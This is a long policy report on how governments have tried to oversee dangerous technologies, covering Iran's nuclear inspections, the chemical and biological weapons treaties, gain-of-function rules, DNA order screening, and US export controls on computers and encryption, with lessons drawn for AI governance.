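On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. At the end of that month, the agency reminded Iran that the check on its highly enriched uranium was overdue, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

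Before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which contains up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or about ten and a half significant quantities. *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (Liechtenstein, 2026, Associated Press) reports a similar figure from the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, who said the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Grossi added that this does not mean Iran has such a weapon. Iran says its programme is entirely peaceful.

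Iran's enriched uranium was in a pure chemical compound, which the IAEA estimates would take one to three weeks to convert into metal weapon components. Inspectors have not been able to check it since June 2025. In February 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored some of it, but they could not show what the vehicles were carrying. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that by June the agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was.

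The IAEA's estimate of the conversion time assumes working plants and finished non-nuclear parts, so it does not mean that Iran could have had a bomb within three weeks. The bombing may also have delayed a bomb by destroying equipment that Iran would need. But the attacks led to the loss of inspections, the most reliable way to measure Iran's progress, and without them other governments cannot easily tell whether that equipment survived.

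Diplomacy has not restored inspectors' access. On 9 September 2026, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council again. Russia and China voted against, and Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action there as unlikely because both can veto it. In November, Iran told the IAEA that talks about inspections could not proceed while the United States was threatening further attacks, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, argued that holding Iran responsible for the disruption meant blaming the victim, according to state-run Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran had let inspectors into some undamaged sites after the first attacks, but since the attacks of February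 2026 they had visited only the power plant at Bushehr, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel.

### How well does the comparison with AI work?

Hatz argues that nuclear history can inform AI governance even where the technologies differ. It provides terms for describing competition between states, examples of failed policies, and evidence that governments have seriously considered radical proposals. Differences can also help if they show why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

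That is a reasonable defence, and the warnings have an audience, since several public figures have proposed an IAEA for AI. However, the 43 works are a favourable sample, because each had to draw explicitly on nuclear history and recommend something for AI. That leaves out most people who think the comparison is useless. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that nuclear technology is a single historical case, so we can't test whether a better Baruch Plan would have worked in the 1940s.

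The comparison works best for supply, because only a few countries could sell enrichment equipment in the 1970s and only a few companies now make the most advanced AI chips or run the strongest models. Inspectors can also count chips, as they can weigh uranium, though chips are harder to find because they give off no radiation. In a 2023 study that Hatz reviews, Baker argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking nuclear treaties, but governments would need to concentrate on hardware and develop the methods in advance.

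Nuclear inspectors look for missing material, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium stolen from a stockpile. This method would not reveal the theft of an AI model, because a thief can copy the model's parameters and leave the original in place. The thief can then make as many further copies as storage allows. Hatz notes that Sastry and colleagues found no direct nuclear parallel for the release of a trained model.

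Private use makes the problem harder still. Under the 1946 act, no American company could own plutonium, whereas businesses developed most of today's AI and offer it to the public. Inspectors at an enrichment plant know that any missing bomb material is serious, but AI misuse often looks like legitimate use. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, and Hatz reports that several of the works contrast this with the shared alarm after Hiroshima.

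Misuse at machine speed differs from the nuclear case most in conversion time. In CrowdStrike's 2025 cases, the average criminal intruder needed 29 minutes to reach a second system. To guarantee a warning before then, defenders would have to check the network and analyse the results in less than 29 minutes, day and night. The IAEA's board usually meets about five times a year, which is too infrequent to be a model for responding that quickly.

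The nuclear approach to timing is more useful where AI contributes to a slow process. For example, the physical steps in making a biological weapon may leave weeks to intervene. Developers also need weeks or months to train a leading model on thousands of chips, and an inspector could visit during that time. Once training is finished, though, someone with access to the model could copy it in hours.

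Some of the works Hatz reviews borrow from the regulation of nuclear power stations instead. In a separate 2024 paper, Wasil and colleagues recommend that AI developers show in advance that their activities keep certain risks below a set limit, as nuclear operators must. Such a rule would not depend on catching misuse in time, but it would cover only developers who apply for permission.

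## How were chemistry and biology governed once knowledge and materials were widespread?

Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on a few rare materials, but most of chemistry and biology depends on common ones. Armies used chlorine as a weapon in the First World War, and water companies buy it by the tonne. The bacterium that causes anthrax lives in soil in much of the world, and universities teach most of the relevant science. Governments therefore left most of the materials in circulation and banned certain uses. They then had to find ways to check how people were using them.

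### How the Chemical Weapons Convention works

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 members. It bans them from developing, making, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons, and it required them to destroy any they owned. *Information About the Convention*, a guide from NACWC, the Indian authority that implements the treaty, gives 2012 as the latest possible deadline for destruction. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles in July 2023.

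The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Article II, as published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Under a rule lawyers call the general-purpose criterion, such a chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

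Under this rule, chlorine is legal in a waterworks tank but is a chemical weapon in a bomb. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions* notes that the rule combines intent with an objective element. A laboratory testing an antidote to the nerve agent sarin might need a few grams of sarin. If inspectors found ten tonnes, they could reject antidote testing as the explanation without knowing anyone's intent.

The criterion also covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet. When drug-discovery software proposed toxic molecules in 2022, making them for use as weapons was already illegal, without any government having to list them.

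Inspectors still need lists, because they cannot check every chemical plant for every possible poison. The convention has three, called schedules.

| Schedule | Uses other than weapons | Example | Main limits and declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Few or none | Sarin | A country may hold at most 1 tonne of all these chemicals together and must declare the sites that make them, apart from laboratories making tiny amounts |
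| 2 | Some commercial uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks | Plants declare yearly amounts above a threshold between 1 kilogram and 1 tonne, depending on the chemical |
| 3 | Large-scale industrial uses | Phosgene, used in plastics | Plants declare production above 30 tonnes a year |

OPCW inspectors visit declared sites to check the declarations. They give 48 hours' notice for Schedule 2 plants and 120 hours for Schedule 3 plants. They also visit some large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because those plants might be able to switch to making weapons. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 industrial inspections a year among roughly 5,000 eligible sites. At that rate, inspectors would visit an average site about once every 20 years, although they visit the riskiest sites much more often.

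The convention provides challenge inspections for suspicious sites that nobody has declared. Any member can demand one anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused country cannot refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. Inspectors may arrive 12 hours after giving notice, and the host then has up to four and a half days to let them into the site. In the convention's first 25 years, no member demanded a challenge inspection. A government that did so would risk embarrassment if inspectors found nothing, and might face a demand in return.

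The treaty binds governments, so each member also needs a criminal law that applies to its own residents. Japan lacked one in June 1994, when members of the religious sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in Matsumoto and killed eight people. That November, police found traces of sarin production near the sect's compound, but making sarin was not yet a crime and they did not raid the compound. In March 1995, the sect attacked the Tokyo subway and killed 13 more people. Japan banned the production of sarin the following month.

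### Slow lists and a determined violator

The Soviet Union developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War. A Russian chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the programme in the early 1990s and published chemical structures in 2008, but members of the Chemical Weapons Convention still did not add the agents to its schedules. In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok agent in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy who had worked for Britain. A woman who was not the target died that July after coming into contact with the poison.

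Britain and its allies held Russia responsible, which Russia denied. According to the Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC*, they expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats, most of them within weeks. Changing the list took much longer. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding Novichoks to Schedule 1. According to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, Russia objected at first but changed its position when members agreed to add other chemicals it had proposed. Members adopted both changes on 27 November 2019. Chemistry World's *Chemical weapons watchdog to add Novichok agents* describes them as the first additions since the convention began.

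According to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1*, the additions took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack. The general-purpose criterion had already made Novichok weapons illegal in 1997, but members did not have to declare sites that made these chemicals or open them to routine inspection until the listing took effect. A law that bans a purpose can therefore cover a new technology immediately, even if the detailed rules that help officials find violators follow years later.

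Syria is a case of a government deliberately breaking the ban. In August 2013, sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the convention that autumn and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. By June 2014, ships had carried them out of the country for destruction. This quickly removed most of the known arsenal, but the attacks continued. Investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW found that government forces had dropped chlorine, which is not on the convention's schedules, and had used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017.

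Russia then vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. In 2018, OPCW members voted to let the organisation itself identify who was responsible for attacks in Syria. Its investigators concluded in January 2023 that the Syrian air force had killed 43 people with chlorine in Douma in April 2018, nearly five years earlier. Members had imposed a mild formal penalty in 2021, suspending Syria's voting rights and some other privileges. After rebels overthrew the government in December 2024, the new authorities invited inspectors in, and the OPCW said it might have to examine more than 100 sites.

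### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, 22 years before its chemical counterpart. It also has a general-purpose criterion, which bans biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. But it has no schedules, mandatory declarations or inspectorate. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council.

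The Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly expanded its weapons programme. Its Biopreparat organisation, founded around 1974, appeared to be a civilian pharmaceutical business and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to send inspectors. As Wasil and colleagues recount, the programme stayed hidden until defectors began exposing it in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence in 1992.

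Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. By 2001, they had a draft of about 200 pages that would have required declarations and allowed visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it that July, arguing that it would not detect cheating and would put the secrets of US drug companies and biodefence laboratories at risk, and the talks collapsed.

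The first American argument is somewhat persuasive, because the methods of nuclear inspectors work poorly on living things. If bacteria divide every 30 minutes, one cell becomes about a million in ten hours. A country could destroy its whole stock before an inspection and regrow it from a single vial afterwards. It might also use the same tanks to make vaccines. But the protocol would at least have let other members ask questions on site about an outbreak like the one in Sverdlovsk.

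Members are now trying again, with more modest aims. A working group has spent four years on seven topics, including compliance and verification, and must deliver its recommendations to a review conference in 2027. It met for the ninth time in August 2026. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports progress on a body that would follow new science, but deep disagreement over controls on transfers of biological materials. Only five days of negotiation remained. When members met again on 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told them that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

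### The Asilomar meeting

Biologists also tried to regulate themselves, without treaties. In the early 1970s, they learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

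In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA research, which combines DNA from different organisms. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched its estimated risk. Riskier experiments had to be done in sealed laboratories with filtered air, using bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside. A few experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound only researchers with NIH money, though many companies followed them voluntarily. When years passed without the feared accidents, the NIH relaxed the rules.

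Asilomar is the best-known case of scientists pausing their own research, and people often recommend it as a model for AI. It worked quickly, with less than two years between the letter proposing the pause and the guidelines. The field was small, most of the scientists worked at universities, and nearly all of them needed public grants. Paul Berg, one of the organizers, wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that such a meeting would be much harder to repeat because so many scientists by then worked for companies.

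Asilomar's organisers had deliberately left biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda. In a 2015 essay, *CRISPR Democracy*, Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha criticised the meeting for reducing a broad public question to one of laboratory safety, which the experts then answered themselves. The narrow agenda probably helped the meeting reach agreement in less than four days. It also left deliberate misuse to the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month later and provided no way to detect Biopreparat. Sealed laboratories protect the public from accidents by careful scientists but do little to stop anyone from releasing a germ deliberately.

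### The H5N1 dispute and American rules on dangerous research

The next major dispute centred on deliberate misuse. The bird flu virus H5N1 has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes between people. In 2011, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Both submitted papers to leading journals. They argued that the results would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Critics feared that there would be an accident or that someone would use the papers as instructions.

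In December 2011, an advisory board to the US government asked the journals to leave the methods out of both papers. The next month, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, which ended up lasting a year. But editors and reviewers had already read the manuscripts, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. The board reversed itself in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, though it split 12 to 6 over Fouchier's paper. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he sent his final manuscript abroad. Both papers appeared in full within three months of the board's reversal.

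The dispute showed that publication is late to intervene, because by then the work is done, several people know how to do it, and other scientists want to check it. In 2012, the US government therefore began requiring reviews of federally funded research on 15 listed agents and toxins. It paused funding for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses in 2014, and replaced the pause in 2017 with case-by-case review by a health department panel.

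According to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and approved almost all of them. The magazine also reports that the NIH kept funding risky experiments on coronaviruses in Wuhan, China, during the pause. NIH officials have denied that those experiments met the definition of the research covered by the pause. Much therefore depended on who applied the definition, usually the agency that funded the work.

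A broader policy followed in 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025 and that universities had prepared for it. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), which required the policy to be revised or replaced within 120 days. The order also directed agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research". It defined this as work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or transmissible and could have serious consequences for society, and it listed seven outcomes that count.

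The White House approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, and released it eight days later. It bans federal funding for the dangerous category. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that researchers and their institutions must declare that proposed work does not fall into that category. A new independent board reviews borderline cases for all agencies. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

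The US health department's statement *Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the possible consequences of research. Like the general-purpose criterion for chemicals, this approach doesn't depend on a list, so it also covers new pathogens. But the chemical rule concerns what someone intends to do with a substance, whereas the American policy depends on researchers predicting what an experiment might produce. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict. About half of the 40 projects suspended since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

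The policy applies to federal money, so it does not ban the same experiment in a privately funded laboratory. It also exempts most work done only on computers, including the design of new biological agents. The government will instead have a group of officials monitor AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The rules apply once someone plans to make what the computer has designed.

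### How suppliers screen orders for DNA

Most people would need to buy DNA to make a designed virus or toxin. A customer uploads a genetic sequence to a supplier's website, and the supplier makes the molecule and mails it. In 2002, scientists showed the danger when they built a poliovirus from synthetic DNA (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). In 2006, a journalist bought a fragment of smallpox DNA.

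Suppliers responded with two kinds of check. In sequence screening, software compares each order with "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and a specialist usually reviews any match. Customer screening establishes who is buying. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds that recent standards agree on a tiered approach. Suppliers should verify every customer's identity, but need to confirm that a customer is a legitimate user with a legitimate purpose only when an order contains a sequence of concern. A vaccine laboratory that passes these checks can therefore still buy DNA encoding part of a dangerous virus.

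The number of specialists limits how many flagged orders a supplier can review. Suppose a supplier receives 10,000 orders a day and its software flags 1% of them, leaving specialists 100 to review. If one order in a million is malicious, one arrives about every 100 days. In that time, the specialists will have cleared about 10,000 harmless orders. If orders grow tenfold, the software can run on more computers, but the supplier needs ten times as many specialists unless it reduces false alarms. Bank fraud teams face the same pressure.

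Screening of DNA orders has been largely voluntary for most of its history. Several large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common procedure. The US government published guidance in 2010, the first of its kind from any national government, and revised it in 2023. But *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) notes that none of this guidance was binding. In most countries, the main legal penalty still comes from export law, according to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*. A supplier can be punished for shipping dangerous DNA abroad without a licence but may face no penalty for selling it at home. Suppliers that screen also bear costs that their competitors can avoid by not screening.

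Tests have found serious weaknesses in screening. In 2023, MIT researchers, with the FBI's approval, ordered pieces of the 1918 pandemic flu virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 delivered. The researchers had disguised the orders, so the result is weaker evidence of how suppliers treat straightforward requests. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins in ways that screening software often missed, though they worked only on computers and did not make the proteins. After software makers updated their products, the software caught an average of 97% of the redesigned versions most likely to remain harmful. The updates took months, which is slow by computer standards but much faster than passing a new law.

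The funder Sentinel Bio has set targets for 2030 that the industry has yet to meet. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want enough secrecy about results that a criminal cannot easily tell which suppliers are careless. That makes public audits harder, since a published list of failures would help criminals as well as honest customers.

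### The law on DNA screening in late 2026

The 2025 executive order gave the White House 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 DNA screening framework. The new policy appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months after that deadline, and will not take full effect until October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main requirements. Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers, which must screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test both the screening software and the suppliers, whereas the old framework relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves.

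The policy does not cover privately funded buyers, so a supplier that sells only to them can continue without screening. A later president can also change the policy. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the rest of the market, but neither had become law by mid-November. The bills have unusual support from the businesses concerned. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter from June, whose signatories include leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

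Outside the United States, the European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to ARI (2026), an American campaign group. Hopkins also describes screening efforts in Britain and New Zealand, and suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty if foreign suppliers have to meet them to sell in the United States.

### Why a shipment leaves time for a check

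A DNA supplier has an advantage over a bank or a network's security team because its product cannot cause harm until it is shipped. Making a gene-length piece of DNA usually takes several days, so a specialist can review the order in the meantime. A review that runs three days over delays an honest customer without helping a criminal. Extra response time adds to the harm in the earlier formula for damage, but extra review time does not, because it comes before any harm starts and the supplier decides how much to take.

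Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country must generally notify the OPCW 30 days before sending a Schedule 1 chemical to another member, and it may not send any to a non-member. The notice period gives officials in both countries enough time to ask what the chemical is for, even if a computer designed it in a second.

The advantage depends on having a supplier who can wait. Benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in the customer's own laboratory, remove the shipment and most of the delay. The new American policy therefore requires the machine to block any job that approved screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. An AI company can also check a request before its model answers, but most customers expect a reply within seconds, which leaves time for a check by software but not by a specialist. When someone runs a downloaded model on a private computer,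 no supplier is involved.

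## What happened when governments limited computer speed and encryption?

A DNA supplier can check an order for dangerous sequences, but a computer seller can't tell from the machine whether its buyer will forecast the weather or simulate a nuclear explosion. The United States therefore controlled computer exports by speed. It also limited the strength of encryption in exported software, because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. Faster hardware undermined each limit in a different way.

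### A speed limit for exported computers

Officials measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. A company needed a licence to export a computer above the limit.

McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, explain that before the 1990s the world had only a few supercomputers to monitor, nearly all of them American. Japan, the other main producer, agreed in 1984 to coordinate its sales with the United States. CoCom, a committee of Western governments, could also block a member's sales to the Soviet bloc until it closed in 1994. Under its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, each member decides for itself what to license.

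The table shows the limit for civilian buyers in China and Russia. Military buyers faced a lower limit from 1996 to 2000, starting at 2,000 MTOPS.

| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) | Multiple of previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
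| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | new unit |

Between 1992 and 2002, the limit rose 974-fold. The number of doublings is:

$$\log_2\left(\frac{190{,}000}{195}\right) \approx 9.9$$

That is about one doubling a year. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted from 1993. Its report *Export Controls* (2002) describes a nearly thousandfold rise in eight years, or one doubling about every ten months.

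The limit also rose unevenly. It stayed the same for three and a half years after January 1996, then rose 27-fold in two and a half years, doubling about every six months. A 1998 law had slowed the government down. It required exporters to give notice before selling China or Russia any machine above 2,000 MTOPS, and a president who wanted to raise that figure had to justify the change to Congress and then wait six months. At the pace of 1999 to 2002, a new limit would have been due for another doubling by the time it took effect.

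By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, or 30 to 60 times the speed that defined a high-performance computer in 1992. Apple had already mocked the rules in a 1999 commercial that showed tanks surrounding a Mac.

### The dispute over the evidence

The 1996 limits rested largely on a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned. In 1995, Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control, and that machines of 7,000 MTOPS would become so by 1997. They reasoned that about two years after a model goes on sale, its first buyers begin to replace it, and the manufacturer loses track of the old machines.

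GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found no empirical evidence for this conclusion. The Stanford researchers had argued that tracking the machines would cost too much but had not estimated the cost. They had also suggested that tracking becomes difficult once a manufacturer has sold between 200 and several thousand units, a range too wide for setting a limit. GAO questioned manufacturers and foreign governments itself, and concluded that China and Russia could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from other countries without restrictions. American companies dominated the market, and Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls.

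The two sides were partly answering different questions. The Stanford researchers asked whether anyone could keep track of American computers after their sale, and GAO asked whether a buyer could find a supplier in another country. A Chinese laboratory might find no supplier outside the United States and still get an American machine through a dealer. In 1997, for example, a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a military research institute in Changsha without a licence. The machine went back to the United States that November.

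Russia's main nuclear weapons laboratory also obtained at least 16 IBM computers without a licence. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. After two years of negotiations, Russia moved the computers to a commercial centre in the same town.

American officials could visit exported computers if the host country let them in. But GAO pointed out that a visit could confirm only where a computer was, not how it was being used. A nuclear inspector who finds all the uranium in place knows that nobody has made a bomb from it, but a computer could be used to design warheads without being moved.

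GAO also complained that nobody had worked out how much harm the exports could do. The government raised the limits in January 1996, but the Energy Department didn't finish its study of the nuclear risks until June 1998. The study found that fast computers would help China most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests, because China already had test data to feed into simulations. A country building its first simple bomb could manage with personal computers.

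### Many slow machines in place of a fast one

GAO's *Export Controls* (December 2000) was harsher, calling the system ineffective because buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. People had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts, while the limit for a single machine was 28,000 MTOPS. Analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security".

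GAO also criticized the unit, MTOPS, because it depended on the processor's clock rate and left out how quickly a computer fetches data from memory or passes it between processors. Erdil later objected to judging AI by clock speed for much the same reason.

The next dispute was over whether a cluster could match a single fast computer. In January 2002, President George W. Bush raised the limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS because manufacturers had told officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would soon be widely available. GAO contacted the ten companies named in the president's report and found that only Unisys was making such a server. The State Department replied that this hardly mattered, since countries could build clusters instead. But Defense Department analysts had concluded in October 2001 that a cluster could not match a single fast machine, and GAO warned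 that the new limit would let countries buy computers they had struggled to build.

Both departments had a point, because how well a cluster works depends on the job. In a simulation of an explosion, each processor handles one region and constantly needs results from its neighbours, so slow links between machines hold up the whole calculation. The same thing happens when a company spreads a language model over too many chips. Clusters were also hard to run. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that without a vendor's software, people had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand.

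In 2006, the government replaced MTOPS with a measure that the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had approved the previous December:

$$\text{APP} = \sum_i W_i R_i$$

APP stands for adjusted peak performance. $R_i$ is the number of high-precision additions and multiplications that processor $i$ can do per second, in trillions (teraflops). The weight $W_i$ is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. Vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, powered many traditional supercomputers. A computer with non-vector processors therefore reached the new limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops at 2.5 trillion operations per second. That would have taken about 390 of the fastest Itanium 2 processors of the time, whereas the 2002 limit corresponded to 32 of the original Itaniums.

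The new unit was better suited to scientific computing, but it did not stop people from linking machines that were each below the limit. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the president had again failed to give Congress a full account of foreign supply, military uses and the effect on national security.

### Encryption as a weapon

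A cluster of computers is ideal for breaking a code by trying every key. One computer can try the first million keys while another tries the next million, and they do not need to communicate until one finds the right key.

An encryption program scrambles a message with a secret key, which is a string of bits. A key of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. Until the end of 1996, the United States classed most encryption software as a munition. Exporting it required a State Department licence, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on applications. From 1992, software companies could get quick approval for mass-market products if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. Netscape therefore offered two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for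 everyone else.

In August 1995, Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, showed that encryption under that limit was weak by breaking a message encrypted with Netscape's export version in eight days. He used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers that would otherwise have been idle.

The Clinton administration also tried to preserve government access to messages inside the United States. In 1993, it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's master key, and police with legal authority for a wiretap could request both halves. Each call carried a data field that identified the master key, along with a 16-bit checksum to verify the field. In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T's Bell Laboratories showed that a user could prevent police from decrypting a call by trying random fields until one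 passed the check. With only 65,536 possible checksums, this took under an hour on average. Few people outside the government bought the phones, and the plan failed within a few years.

Daniel Bernstein sued in 1995 to challenge the export rules. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department had told him he needed a licence to publish it. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and an appeals panel sided with Bernstein in May 1999. The full appeals court then withdrew the panel's ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the case never produced a binding precedent from a higher court. Meanwhile, because the rules did not cover printed books, supporters of the encryption program PGP published its source code on paper, and volunteers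 in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

### How long does it take to try every key?

The official American standard for civilian encryption, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), used 56-bit keys. In 1997, volunteers linked thousands of ordinary computers over the internet and found a DES key in about three months. Robert Litt, a senior Justice Department official, cited that effort to Congress in March 1998 as proof that police could not simply break the codes criminals used.

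Four months later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that also backed Bernstein's lawsuit, unveiled a machine built only to search for DES keys. It cost less than $250,000, contained more than 1,800 custom chips and tested about 90 billion keys per second. The time for a full search is the number of keys divided by that speed:

$$\frac{2^{56}}{90 \times 10^9} \approx 800{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 9.3\ \text{days}$$

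| Key length | Example | Full search at 90 billion keys per second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Export software | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | DES | 9.3 days |
| 80 bits | Clipper chip | about 430,000 years |
| 128 bits | Netscape's American version | about 10²⁰ years |

On average, a search finds the right key after trying half of the possible keys. In a public contest in July 1998, the machine found it after 56 hours, having tried about a quarter of them. The decrypted message began, "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys."

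Lengthening a key from 56 to 128 bits offsets 72 doublings of an attacker's speed, while the user's computer does only slightly more work. If attackers' machines doubled in speed every year, adding one bit a year would keep the user just as safe. Exponential growth in hardware speed therefore need not favour the attacker, as long as defenders are allowed to use longer keys. The export rules prevented many people abroad from using them.

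The government loosened the rules in stages. At the end of 1996, it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use list and let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover keys. It dropped that condition in 1998. In January 2000, it allowed exports of mass-market encryption with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review.

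The old limits kept causing harm long afterwards. In March 2015, researchers found that about a third of encrypted websites, many of them American, still accepted the weak keys of the 1990s export versions. An attacker who could intercept a connection could trick some browsers into using such a key, then break it within hours using about $100 of rented computing.

### Who should hear first about a broken code?

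Longer keys protect only against attackers who try every possible key. A mathematical shortcut can make even a very long key useless, so the NSA has also taken an interest in what researchers publish.

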